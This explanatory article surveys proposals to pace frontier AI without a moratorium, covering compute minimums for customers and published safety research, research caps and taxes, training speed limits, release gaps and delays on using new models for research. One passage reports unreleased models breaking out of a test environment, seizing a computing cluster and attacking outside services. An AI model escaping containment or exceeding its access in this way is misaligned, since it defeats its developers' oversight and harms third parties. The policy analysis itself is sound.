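# Slowing frontier AI without a moratorium on training

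## What the alternatives to a moratorium are, and where AI companies' compute goes

A moratorium on frontier AI is a temporary or indefinite ban on training AI models above some size or capability. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of them. Campaigners have called for moratoriums since 2023. Other proposals, most of them from the second half of 2026, would let training continue but slow the growth of AI capabilities, mainly by limiting how much of its computing power a company may spend on improving its models. How well such a limit would work depends on how companies now use their computing power, and there is little public evidence on this.

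### What a moratorium forbids

The best-known call for a moratorium came in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked for a six-month halt to training anything more capable than GPT-4. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Both texts are short appeals that include no means of enforcement.

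*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The treaty limits training by FLOP, or floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that an AI chip performs. It would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10<sup>23</sup>. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a developer would have to submit code and data in advance, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on the site. Anyone could train freely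 below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform in about a week. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, three times the maximum the treaty would allow.

The draft would let people go on using existing models, but it would forbid research into better training methods, because better algorithms would let developers train more capable models under the 10<sup>24</sup> limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements reduce the number of operations needed to reach a fixed level of capability about threefold every year. At that rate, a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 would fit under the limit after one year. The draft would also move every cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s into monitored facilities. Its drafters expect the halt to last for decades if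 necessary.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, sketched a "Compute Pause Button" with the same purpose. They would put more of the control into the hardware, through limits built into the chips and a registry of their owners. An expert panel would revise the threshold as algorithms improve.

### Slowing without stopping

Pacing means deliberately delaying the date at which AI of a given capability is developed, whether or not training stops. The word came into wider use in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for it. About a week later, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published a set of proposals called *How to pace the US frontier*. One proposal shows how close pacing can come to a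 moratorium. The government would require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute (the work done by their AI chips) on external inference, which means running finished models for outside customers. Research could continue on the remaining compute if the minimum were 70%, but a 100% minimum would leave no chips for training, and the group regards that version as a pause.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for restraint because making each generation of AI safe takes time, and developers will fail if the next generation arrives before they have had that time. AI models that do safety research shorten the work, but they also need time.

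There are two main arguments for slowing AI progress rather than halting it. The first is about timing. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof describes a "critical window", the range of capability, before a danger arrives, in which preparing for it is most productive. In this window, researchers can experiment on models that resemble the dangerous ones and use those models as assistants. If a halt comes too early, researchers have less to learn during it, while advances in chips and algorithms build up and can be used once it ends. The second argument is about the benefits a halt could delay and the risk of a poorly planned response. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, stresses the growth and new medicines that better AI might bring, and warns that unprepared politicians may respond to a scare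 with a blunt measure such as a ban on data centres. IFP's version of pacing would begin only when some research activity crossed a threshold of severe risk, and it might still leave AI improving much faster than it does today.

MIRI's researchers reject this approach because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They argue that if capabilities keep rising during a slowdown, developers could reach dangerous ones before detecting them. And once a model can automate much of AI research, inspectors have to police the running of models as well as their training, which is far more intrusive. The blogger felipecalerof concedes much of this: a pause could be right if harm arrives abruptly, if no leading indicator warns of it, or if preparation takes more time than a slowdown would provide. The dispute is therefore more about whether tests can show a danger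 approaching, and how much models just short of dangerous can contribute to safety, than about the value of time.

### Where the compute goes

Most of what makes AI models better happens outside the training runs that produce named products. The common division of a company's compute into training and use is therefore too coarse for pacing AI development.

The final training run is the easiest use of compute to identify, and it accounts for a small part of spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies for the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 9.6%, went to final runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. For two much smaller Chinese companies, whose stock-market filings disclosed their research spending, the shares were 12.3%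 (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and drops to about 12% without that model family. The common claim that final runs take a tenth of research compute therefore rests on an estimate for one frontier company in 2024, with rough support from two companies behind the frontier whose data end in 2025. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the operations performed than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a well-tuned final run does.

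Companies use the rest of their compute for experiments and preparatory work. They test ideas at several scales, generate synthetic training data and train models that they never release. This work shows them which methods are effective, and a competitor who learns the results can skip much of the experimentation. A cap on the size of individual training runs would therefore, by itself, leave most research spending unaffected.

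Internal inference means running models for the company's own purposes. It includes coding agents that write and run software for the research staff, safety evaluations, and the attempts a model makes at graded tasks during reinforcement learning. Much of it counts as research compute. External inference serves customers and brings in revenue, but uses the same chips and often the same models. The two overlap, because a company can train its next model on customers' conversations with its models.

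Companies rarely publish how the total divides between research and customers, so even the rough split is uncertain. The best recent figures for a frontier developer rest on press reports. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on training, which it took to mean all research compute, and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40. It derived the inference figure from Anthropic's reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, assigning the remaining 60% of revenue to the cost of running models.

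A two-way split like this doesn't show safety work or idle chips separately. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), by two members of the AI Futures Project, proposes that companies publish how they use their compute, and includes a more detailed, illustrative disclosure. In this example, 64% of compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 19% to serving customers, 2% to serving customers in ways that also feed back into training, 4% to classifiers that screen for misuse, and 4% to research with little effect on capabilities. The other 7% sits idle, as spare machines, downtime or new racks not yet in service. The example leans further towards research than the Anthropic estimate, since customer-related uses, including the classifiers, total only a quarter of compute. The true share of safety research is hard to establish even with full access, because many projects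 make a model both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, whatever else it achieves.

The spending behind these percentages is growing fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Still, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half.

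### AI that does AI research

AI companies used to spend their research compute on experiments that people designed and ran. Increasingly, they also use it to run AI models that do the research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The exact share deserves some caution because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate and people still supervised the work, but the increase is hard to doubt. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 show that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month.

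Speed is a concern because better models can do more of the research, which produces better models sooner and leaves people less time to test and correct each generation. IFP distinguishes two ways this could do harm. Dangers that would have come later, such as help with designing a virus, could come before anyone has built defences. Human oversight could also weaken just as the models grow more capable. Some incidents already support the second concern. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

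How close the loop is to closing remains disputed, but evidence increasingly suggests that it is getting closer. IFP's report cites a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. The report also cites an estimate that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles about every seven months, but that figure is out of date. In November 2026, METR, which measures these "time horizons", put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

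In August 2026 it was less clear whether automation had already sped up the growth of capabilities in general. Anthropic's own benchmarks placed its Mythos models on a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration. IFP also allows that full automation might only keep the present trend going, if data run short or if skill at problems with checkable answers doesn't carry over to messier ones. Sceptics who expect this have less reason to want pacing, but they also have less to lose from a rule that takes effect only when AI speeds up research.

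### The kinds of proposal

Proposals for pacing AI differ in their targets and methods. The blogger felipecalerof names four targets: research, training, deployment and the supply of chips. The AI Futures Project's longer list adds human researchers and measured risk. There are fewer methods: a minimum or maximum for some use of compute, a tax, a mandatory delay, or a condition that a company must meet before it proceeds.

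| Acts on | Means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Floor | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research (AI Futures Project) |
| Research | Cap and tax | A yearly limit on each company's research compute, with a rising tax below it (felipecalerof) |
| Research | Delay | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may assist AI research (AI Futures Project) |
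| Research | Condition | Work continues while outside assessors judge the risk to be under a set limit (AI Futures Project) |
| Training | Cap | A ceiling on the operations in any single run, as a backstop (felipecalerof) |
| Deployment | Tax | A charge on running the most capable models, to slow job losses (felipecalerof) |
| Chips | Cap | A halt to new data centres, which felipecalerof rejects because it hits customers as hard as research |

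The AI Futures Project has the US government in mind as the enforcer, but companies could also commit to limits themselves, or governments could make binding agreements with each other. Carlsmith points out that a company with a lead can slow down on its own only until its rivals catch up.

Setting a minimum share of compute for customers in effect caps the share that goes to research, but not the amount. If a company cut research from 60% to 20% of its compute spending while the total kept growing fourfold a year, its research spending would be back to its previous level in under ten months.

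## Reserving compute for customers and for published safety research

The AI Futures Project's most developed proposal would require a frontier company to spend at least 70% of its compute on external inference and at least 25% on safety research whose results and code it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities. The group combines the two minimums so that companies keep most of their revenue and some of the compute diverted from capabilities work goes into making AI safer.

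To meet these minimums, Dean and Larsen's illustrative company would have to raise customers' share of its compute from 21% to 70%. The share for research with little effect on capabilities would grow about sixfold, and the share for capabilities research would fall from 64% to 5%. In Dean and Larsen's own, milder example of a slowdown, published three months later, customers get 51% of compute, misuse classifiers 11%, research with little effect on capabilities 11%, and capabilities about 20%.

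In both versions of that example, 7% of compute sits idle, but the two minimums would leave only 5% unreserved. A regulator would therefore have to measure the shares against compute in use, not against every chip a company holds. It would also have to decide whether running misuse classifiers counts as serving customers.

### Why a 100% minimum amounts to a pause

Under a 100% minimum, any chip not serving customers would have to sit idle. Besides ending training and experiments, this would stop staff from using the company's own coding agents, because internal inference doesn't count towards the minimum. The AI Futures Project suggests this version as a stopgap, to be relaxed once better rules are ready, because a government could impose it with little preparation.

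The pause would not stop all progress. A company that expected the rule could generate a large stock of training data beforehand and use it when the rule ended. Its researchers could also keep developing better methods, including ways to run models more cheaply. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid much of that research but allow small training runs. A 100% minimum would prevent the companies it covers from doing even those runs, and it would also stop safety experiments. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt safety experiments, but an exemption would again require deciding what counts as safety research.

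### Publication in place of a definition

Because much safety research also makes models more capable, a company could pass off capabilities work as safety. It knows far more than a regulator about what each project is for. The AI Futures Project tries to avoid disputes over purpose by asking whether the company published the work, which is easier to answer. A company that used the reserved compute for capabilities research would fund the work alone and share the results with all its competitors. A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety non-profits. The group credits the idea to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger.

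This incentive is weaker for the largest companies. A new training method is more useful to a company with a hundred thousand chips than to a rival with a thousand, so the largest companies might still benefit from publishing some capabilities research. Publication also does little to make the research good, and a company could fill its quota with harmless work that nobody needs. People also disagree about what the quota should include. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's website wanted part of it set aside for studying whether models can suffer.

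The bigger drawback is that publication requirements make the research less useful. A company that must publish all the code behind an experiment will keep its best algorithms and production code out of it. Its safety staff would then study older or simplified systems, and their findings might not hold for the models that matter most. Foreign competitors could also read the results, which is one reason the group would not ask American companies acting alone to publish all their AI research.

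The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost even if companies used it all for capabilities work. Companies would publish results by default, along with all code except types agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure companies published any advance in capabilities. Regulators would adjust these rules until the reserved compute produced safety results without much capability progress, and only then raise the minimum towards 25%.

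Even then, the group expects some of the safety research to advance capabilities. In its modelling, it assumes that the 25% of compute used for safety would help capabilities as much as another 5% used directly for capabilities research. That would double the effective share for capabilities research, from 5% to 10%. No company has yet run a published-research quota that could test this assumption.

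The group considers another approach nearly as good, in which auditors judge whether work is safety research and estimate how much it would improve the company's frontier models. Dean and Larsen's proposal is closer to this one. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the work, and each company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it had labelled as not improving capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. A project that used a tenth of that compute would have about a 96% chance of appearing in 30 independent draws. This exposes much less of a company's code, but it also depends on someone's judgment of what each project does.

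### Keeping customers' use out of training

A company could get around the customer minimum by selling inference to a friendly firm. The sale would count as serving customers, but the firm would use the inference to generate training data or to run a model through practice tasks, grade the results and sell the best of them back. The company could also train on its logs of ordinary customers' conversations. To prevent both, the AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customer data or anything else they retain from external inference.

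If a company trains on a customer's conversation, even after paraphrasing it, Dean and Larsen would count the compute used for that conversation towards capabilities, instead of only banning the practice.

Both bans would cause practical problems. Contractors paid to write training examples can use chatbots, so a company that intends to comply may still buy machine-written text. A strict ban on training with customer data would also stop a company from using real misuse attempts to improve its misuse classifiers, unless regulators made an exception.

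Companies could also get around the bans through competitors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could use another company's publicly available models for its own AI research. Two companies could then each count their sales to the other as external inference while both got research done. Regulators could prevent this by counting purchased inference toward the buyer's research compute, but that would require records of compute the company neither owns nor rents. Dean and Larsen name outside compute as one of the two loopholes that worry them most, partly because companies can gradually start using it without planning to deceive anyone.

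### When training consists mostly of inference

A growing part of training is inference, so a rule that favours inference over training might seem easy to evade. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a checker scores the attempts (called rollouts), and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The adjusted model then makes the next set of rollouts. The model generates rollouts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as it does when answering a customer, and often with the same software.

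Rollouts take up most of the training time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured their share of an average training step at 49% for fairly short answers and 58% for longer chains of reasoning. Earlier measurements they collected range from about 70% to more than 90%. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers could be up to 16,000 tokens long, and over 95% when the limit was at least twice that. Rollouts' share of computation is probably lower than their share of time, because chips that finish short answers often sit idle until the longest one is done.

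Developers can also use inference to train a better model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a cycle in which a developer lets a model think for longer, trains a new model to give the same answers without the extra thinking, and repeats. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way. Its neural network guided a search through possible moves, the search found better moves than the network would have picked alone, and training taught the network to predict them. After 29 million games against itself, the network played at a professional level without search. Ord was unsure whether the cycle would work for language models, since no company was known to have achieved this by October 2025.

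The customer minimum can cope with this because it counts only external inference. Rollouts are internal, since Dean and Larsen's scheme classifies inference by who asked for the output and whether it later feeds into training. This is an advantage over laws that single out models by the size of their training runs. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that such laws, including the EU's AI Act with its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, fit poorly once companies gain capability by other means.

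The drawback is that the rule depends more on records than on anything an inspector can see in the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that monitors can currently distinguish training from inference by the pattern of computation, but warns that the patterns may converge. Even a perfect monitor of this kind would misclassify rollouts. Inspectors can't rely on the location of the chips either, because one method in the survey by Gholipour and colleagues generates rollouts on idle customer-serving chips.

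An auditor with access to the software could still look for three features of training that ordinary customer use lacks. During training, the company has a whole batch of tasks in advance and can reorder them, the model's weights change with every update, and the system keeps each token's probability for use in the next update.

### Whether customers could pay for it

Money from customers could undo part of the slowdown. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that revenue gives a company the means and a reason to spend more on AI. While the minimums apply, no more than 5% of the chips bought with that revenue could go to capabilities research. But if total spending kept growing fourfold a year, a company that cut capabilities research from 64% to 5% of its spending would return to its old level of research spending in about 22 months, or 16 months if leakage from safety work doubled the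 effective share. Growth might slow under the rule, since investors are partly paying for the promise of better models. Once the rule ended, the company could also use all the extra chips for research.

The same revenue makes the rule tolerable for companies, provided they can sell as much as it requires. Demand looks strong. Amazon's chief executive said that large blocks of its cloud capacity were mostly sold out through 2027, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reported that Google's Sundar Pichai said in October 2026 that frontier research gets first claim on the company's computing capacity, even though this can limit cloud sales. A customer minimum would reverse that priority. But neither statement shows that buyers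 want three times as much inference from today's models. AI developers are large cloud customers, and some of the demand is for research compute that the rule would take away.

A rough calculation suggests the business could work. If serving customers costs 60% of revenue, as Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic in 2025, a company that spent $70 of every $100 of compute on customers would earn about $117, enough to cover all its compute and leave $17 towards salaries and other costs. Anthropic's revenue that year covered only about two-thirds of its compute spending. But prices would probably fall if every frontier company tripled its supply at once. They would fall further if customers had been paying extra for the newest model and new models became rare.

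Some supporters of a narrow pause go further and argue that halting AI self-improvement would speed up other benefits for some years. They regard only a small part of AI work as deeply dangerous, mainly AI research, chip design and the coding that supports them. Existing models could keep helping people write software, prove theorems and study proteins. Companies could also move the money and staff they now devote to automating AI research into specialised models for biology or materials science. They would then have a profitable business to protect, and less reason to break the rules than if a pause threatened to close them.

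The first half of this argument supports the customer minimum well. Most businesses and scientists have hardly begun to use what current models can do, and more serving capacity would help them. The second half needs a different rule, because building a specialised biology model is training. Under the 70% and 25% minimums, that training would have to fit into the last 5% of compute, and a 100% minimum would forbid it. A ban aimed only at self-improvement would allow such models, but inspectors would have to judge the datasets and practice tasks behind each training run. Companies could argue, sometimes correctly, that practice at machine-learning research also helps a model with biology. Over a longer period, the benefits would also be smaller than those of a world with safe and much more capable AI.

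### What wider use would bring

Tripling the compute that serves customers would give people more chances to misuse AI. The added danger is limited because the models on sale would mostly be ones the public could already use. But a fixed model can do more when a customer pays for more computation on each task. Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much inference can improve performance about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text), although the gains often level off. Someone seeking help with a weapon needs high performance on only a few tasks. To handle the extra traffic, Dean and Larsen's example raises the compute for misuse classifiers from 4% to 11%, slightly faster than customer use grows. This would let a company keep checking the same proportion of conversations, but would not make each check more accurate.

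The customer minimum is harder to reconcile with concern about job losses, because it would encourage heavy use of powerful models. The deployment tax that felipecalerof proposes would discourage such use. A government worried about both research and jobs could let companies use some compute for safety work or public purposes such as defence, or leave it idle, but each option would reduce their revenue.

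Wider use helps public oversight because people can examine and debate models they can try. Ord warns that companies can use inference internally to improve their best models without outsiders knowing. Reserving a minimum amount of compute for customers only partly corrects this, since a company could sell an older model and keep its newest one for its remaining research.

Some customers will use the extra inference for their own AI research. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an informal conversation with a contributor to Anima Labs, includes the argument that capabilities research needs fairly little compute. On this view, outsiders avoid this research mainly because they expect the frontier companies to succeed first, and they would take it up if a rule held those companies back. The conversation offers no measurements, and the amount frontier companies spend on experiments suggests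 that compute matters a good deal. Still, if Epoch AI is right that the five largest developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, outsiders have plenty of chips. A minimum that covered only the frontier companies would give these outsiders more capable assistants and a better chance of catching up. Regulators could extend the rule to any company whose research compute exceeded some threshold, though that would not cover a small group with a good idea.

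### Cheaper inference

As inference becomes more efficient, a fixed share of compute supports more work, and this applies to the 5% left for capabilities as much as to the 70% for customers. The survey by Gholipour and colleagues covers 80 ways to make rollouts more efficient. In one, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which made training 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast in tests on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Another skips tasks that it predicts will be too easy or too hard to teach the model anything, and it achieved similar results with 75% to 79% fewer rollouts. These savings overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total. Frontier companies may already use similar methods, so it is unclear how much more they could save.

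Neither minimum would stop this kind of progress. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure the capabilities of the companies' internal models and raise the minimums if the models improve too fast. Raising the minimums works better if they start low. With only 5% of compute left for capabilities research, a doubling of efficiency would cancel out a cut to 2.5%.

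## Caps, taxes and delays on AI research

A company under a customer minimum can still expand its research by buying more chips. Limiting the amount of compute used for research, rather than the share, would prevent that. Suppose the company in Dean and Larsen's example, which uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, had to hold that amount steady while its total compute grew fourfold a year. Research would fall to 16% of the total after one year and 4% after two. The AI Futures Project's two minimums would leave 5% for research from the first day. The fixed limit would lead to a similar share but give the company two years to find buyers for its new capacity.

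### A cap with a tax below it

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from felipecalerof, who would give each company a yearly cap on research compute. The cap would count operations across all research, including failed runs, because companies can more easily manipulate figures for spending or chip-hours. Below the cap, companies would pay a tax on research compute above a threshold high enough to exempt small companies. The tax rate on additional compute would rise with use, from very low just above the threshold to high near the cap.

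A separate ceiling on single training runs backs up the yearly cap by preventing a company from putting its whole allowance into one enormous run. The ceiling also works sooner than the cap, because less research this year mainly means weaker methods in later years, while a company can quickly get a better model by scaling up methods it already has. A very large run is hard to disguise, whereas a dishonest company might label thousands of small experiments as inference.

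A company could get a higher cap if it had an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that it can manage the risks of faster progress. Companies would then have a reason to do safety research, since it could get them more research compute. But approving a safety case takes expert judgment, which a simple numerical cap avoids.

Companies would look for ways around the cap. One might split into several firms, each with its own allowance, so regulators would have to count related firms as one. Some uses are hard to classify, such as running models for the finance department. felipecalerof would count any computing that a company controls or buys, including access to other companies' models, if the output helps its research. As a rough check, an auditor could subtract customers' use from a company's total compute and compare the remainder with the research compute it reports.

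Even if companies honestly follow a company-level cap, it holds back the leaders while followers catch up, which leaves more companies at the frontier. Research findings also spread between companies, so felipecalerof concedes that the whole field might need a cap too.

The cap has to bind every leading company to achieve much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies in a "takeoff", the period between the Automated Coder (an AI that fully automates software engineering) and AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually everything. The takeoff lasts 18 months when the companies race and 69 months when they share a common limit on the fraction of compute used for research. If one company adopts the limit alone, its rivals slow down less than they would under a common limit. Neither number is a forecast, because the 18 months is an assumption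 from the AI Futures Project and the 69 months depends heavily on how much safety research achieves in the model.

### When a cap suits a harm better than a tax

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies to AI research a comparison of caps and taxes that economists have used since a 1974 paper by Martin Weitzman. A cap limits how much research companies may do, but the regulator doesn't know what it will cost them, while a tax sets the cost of each extra unit and leaves the regulator to guess how far companies will cut back. The choice depends on which mistake does more damage. A cap is safer if harm jumps once research passes some point, as it might with an AI that escapes control, because a wrong guess about the quantity could be disastrous. If harm rises gradually, as job losses might, a somewhat wrong quantity matters less, and a tax avoids the danger of crippling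 the industry with a cap that is too low.

A tax also lets the most valuable work continue, since companies will drop their least valuable experiments first. But felipecalerof concedes that the companies willing to pay the most may be the ones doing the riskiest research. In Gan's racing model, companies hurry mostly because of the commercial prize for arriving early, so a tax would have to be large compared with that prize to slow them much. Better algorithms also make each unit of compute more useful, so companies would be more willing to pay the same rate every year unless the government kept raising it.

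Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that AI taxes can discourage harmful activity, fund regulators and compensate people harmed by AI. They also warn that governments may struggle to measure the activity they want to tax, and that a tax may drive that activity elsewhere or hinder useful innovation.

Trading research permits as companies trade carbon permits would suit AI poorly, according to felipecalerof, although it seems to combine a firm cap with a market price. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, but an operation in a frontier company's research is more dangerous than one at a start-up. If start-ups could sell their permits to frontier companies, trading would move research to where it is riskiest. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes permit trading for AI to reward efficiency and make AI more accessible and sustainable.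 Rewarding efficiency conflicts with pacing, because a more efficient company gets more capability from each operation.

A flat tax on every token sold would target how much people use AI, but catastrophic risk comes mainly from how capable the best models are. The tax would slow research only indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, defend token taxes for a different purpose: to protect living standards and government revenue as AI replaces workers. A government would collect their surcharge where customers buy the tokens, so a country without data centres could still tax AI. Regulators would first check token counts from outside and later audit companies' internal systems. felipecalerof accepts that a token tax targets the right activity for dealing with job losses, but objects that a flat rate also penalises AI that helps people do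 their jobs.

Bans on new data centres, by contrast, are too broad. felipecalerof notes that they would also hold back specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and the spread of weaker models that could help institutions learn to cope with AI. IFP also objects that a ban would keep new computing power from being used on other problems. A ban might not slow research much either. Google already gives frontier research first claim on its computing capacity, and if other companies did the same, most of the shortage would fall on customers.

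### A deployment tax for job losses

To address job losses, felipecalerof proposes a tax on running AI models, at a rate that rises with their capability. The proposal assumes that weaker models mostly help workers, while the most capable ones are more likely to replace them. The government would test this assumption before relying on it. If job losses rose with total AI use instead, a flat tax would fit better, and if AI was not replacing workers, no tax would be needed.

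Setting the tax rate requires measuring capability, and simple measures such as the computation spent on each query are unreliable. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit how high the tax can go, and the limit falls as they improve. Suppose a task costs $10 with a leading model and $6 with an open one, and the leading model's better work is worth $5 more to the employer. A tax of more than $1 on the leading model would then make the open model the better deal. The government would lose the revenue, and the worker might still lose the job. Taxing cloud companies that host open models would help only until employers ran the models on their own machines.

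Some economists doubt that a tax on AI is the right remedy. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that automation lowers prices, which raises consumption and investment and eventually creates more jobs than it removes. It recommends training and better unemployment insurance instead. Its argument is weaker if AI can also do most of the new jobs. According to PYMNTS, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford suggested that governments should first correct a bias in existing taxes. A company that replaces workers with machines pays less tax in total than one that employs people, partly because it no longer pays payroll tax. Lower taxes on employment would have an advantage over the deployment tax, because they would favour hiring people over using either leading or free models.

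### Speed limits on training and releases

A speed limit caps the yearly growth of AI training at a fixed percentage. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 blog post, proposes that the largest training runs should grow by at most 58% a year until 2050. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) According to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, tenfold growth takes about a year and a half, compared with five years under the limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts delays in building larger data centres but says training runs might still grow fivefold a year, in which case the limit would still slow companies down.

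The post counts a major algorithmic advance as extra compute, which makes the limit much stricter than it looks. If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability threefold every year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, training runs would have to shrink by almost half each year to stay within the limit. If the limit covered only the operations performed, companies could use 58% more compute and threefold better algorithms to improve their models as much as an almost fivefold increase in compute alone would. To enforce the post's limit, regulators would have to estimate algorithmic progress, which is much harder than counting operations.

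In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute for training and experiments halves the growth rate of the time horizons that METR measures. Cutting annual compute growth from 4.5-fold to 1.58-fold would reduce the growth rate by about 70%, lengthening METR's latest doubling time from 3.6 months to about a year. But a limit on training runs doesn't slow experiments, and the model excludes progress that feeds on itself through software alone, which is the case that most worries supporters of pacing.

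Where the limit starts matters as much as how fast it rises. The 2023 post starts from 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 2022, which gives a limit of 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> for 2026, about twice what DeepSeek-V3 used. GPT-4 used an estimated 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and would not have been allowed until March 2029. The limit would have been a six-year moratorium on anything larger than GPT-4. The post uses a past date so that nobody gains by delaying negotiations. One commenter replied that companies without a model like GPT-4 would never accept years of second-class status. A limit based on the largest model on the day of an agreement would be easier to accept, but it would reward companies for training as large a model as possible beforehand.

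Regulators could also adjust the limit as they learn more. In a 2026 paper that Gan cites, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across the different ways of learning about a technology's dangers.

Slowing releases would be simpler to check, because anyone can see when a company releases a model. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a minimum gap between a company's frontier releases. The gap would grow by about two weeks after each release until it reached perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. The post assumes a starting gap of four to six weeks, so companies would reach 12 weeks after three or four steps. It compares this gradual schedule with the New START nuclear arms treaty, which gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet its limits. Outsiders would use the time between releases for safety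 testing, and the companies could shorten the gaps again if a developer outside the agreement raced ahead. An agreement would still have to define which releases count as frontier models.

The drawback is that the gap limits only what the public receives. A company could keep training, use its best models for its own research and make a bigger jump at each release. Companies may also stop releasing their best models. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who extended the trend in release dates and got about one new frontier model a day by January 2027. He suspected that companies would by then keep new models private by default. He would prefer deliberate "buffers" between large increases in capability, and those would have to cover internal models to work.

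A pending US Senate bill, the Secure AI Act, comes closest to requiring such a delay. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, it would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days in advance. The government would have a short time to examine each model, but the bill would set no minimum gap between models.

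### Only older models for AI research

The AI Futures Project also proposes delaying the use of new models for AI research inside AI companies. A model could carry out or assist AI research only after a set time, perhaps nine months, had passed since its training ended. The company could still sell the model immediately.

The rule has little effect when progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is then almost as good as the newest. The older model can handle tasks about two-fifths as long as the newest can if time horizons double every seven months, but less than a fifth as long if they double every 3.6 months. Research speed follows the same pattern in Gan's scenario. Nine months into an unrestrained takeoff, the newest model makes research about 1.5 times as fast as the first one did with the same compute, so a company limited to the first model would lose a third of its speed. By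 month 18, the newest model makes research ten times as fast, so a company limited to the month-nine model and its 1.5-fold gain would lose about 85% of its speed. If the rule were in force from the start, however, the month-18 model would take much longer to build.

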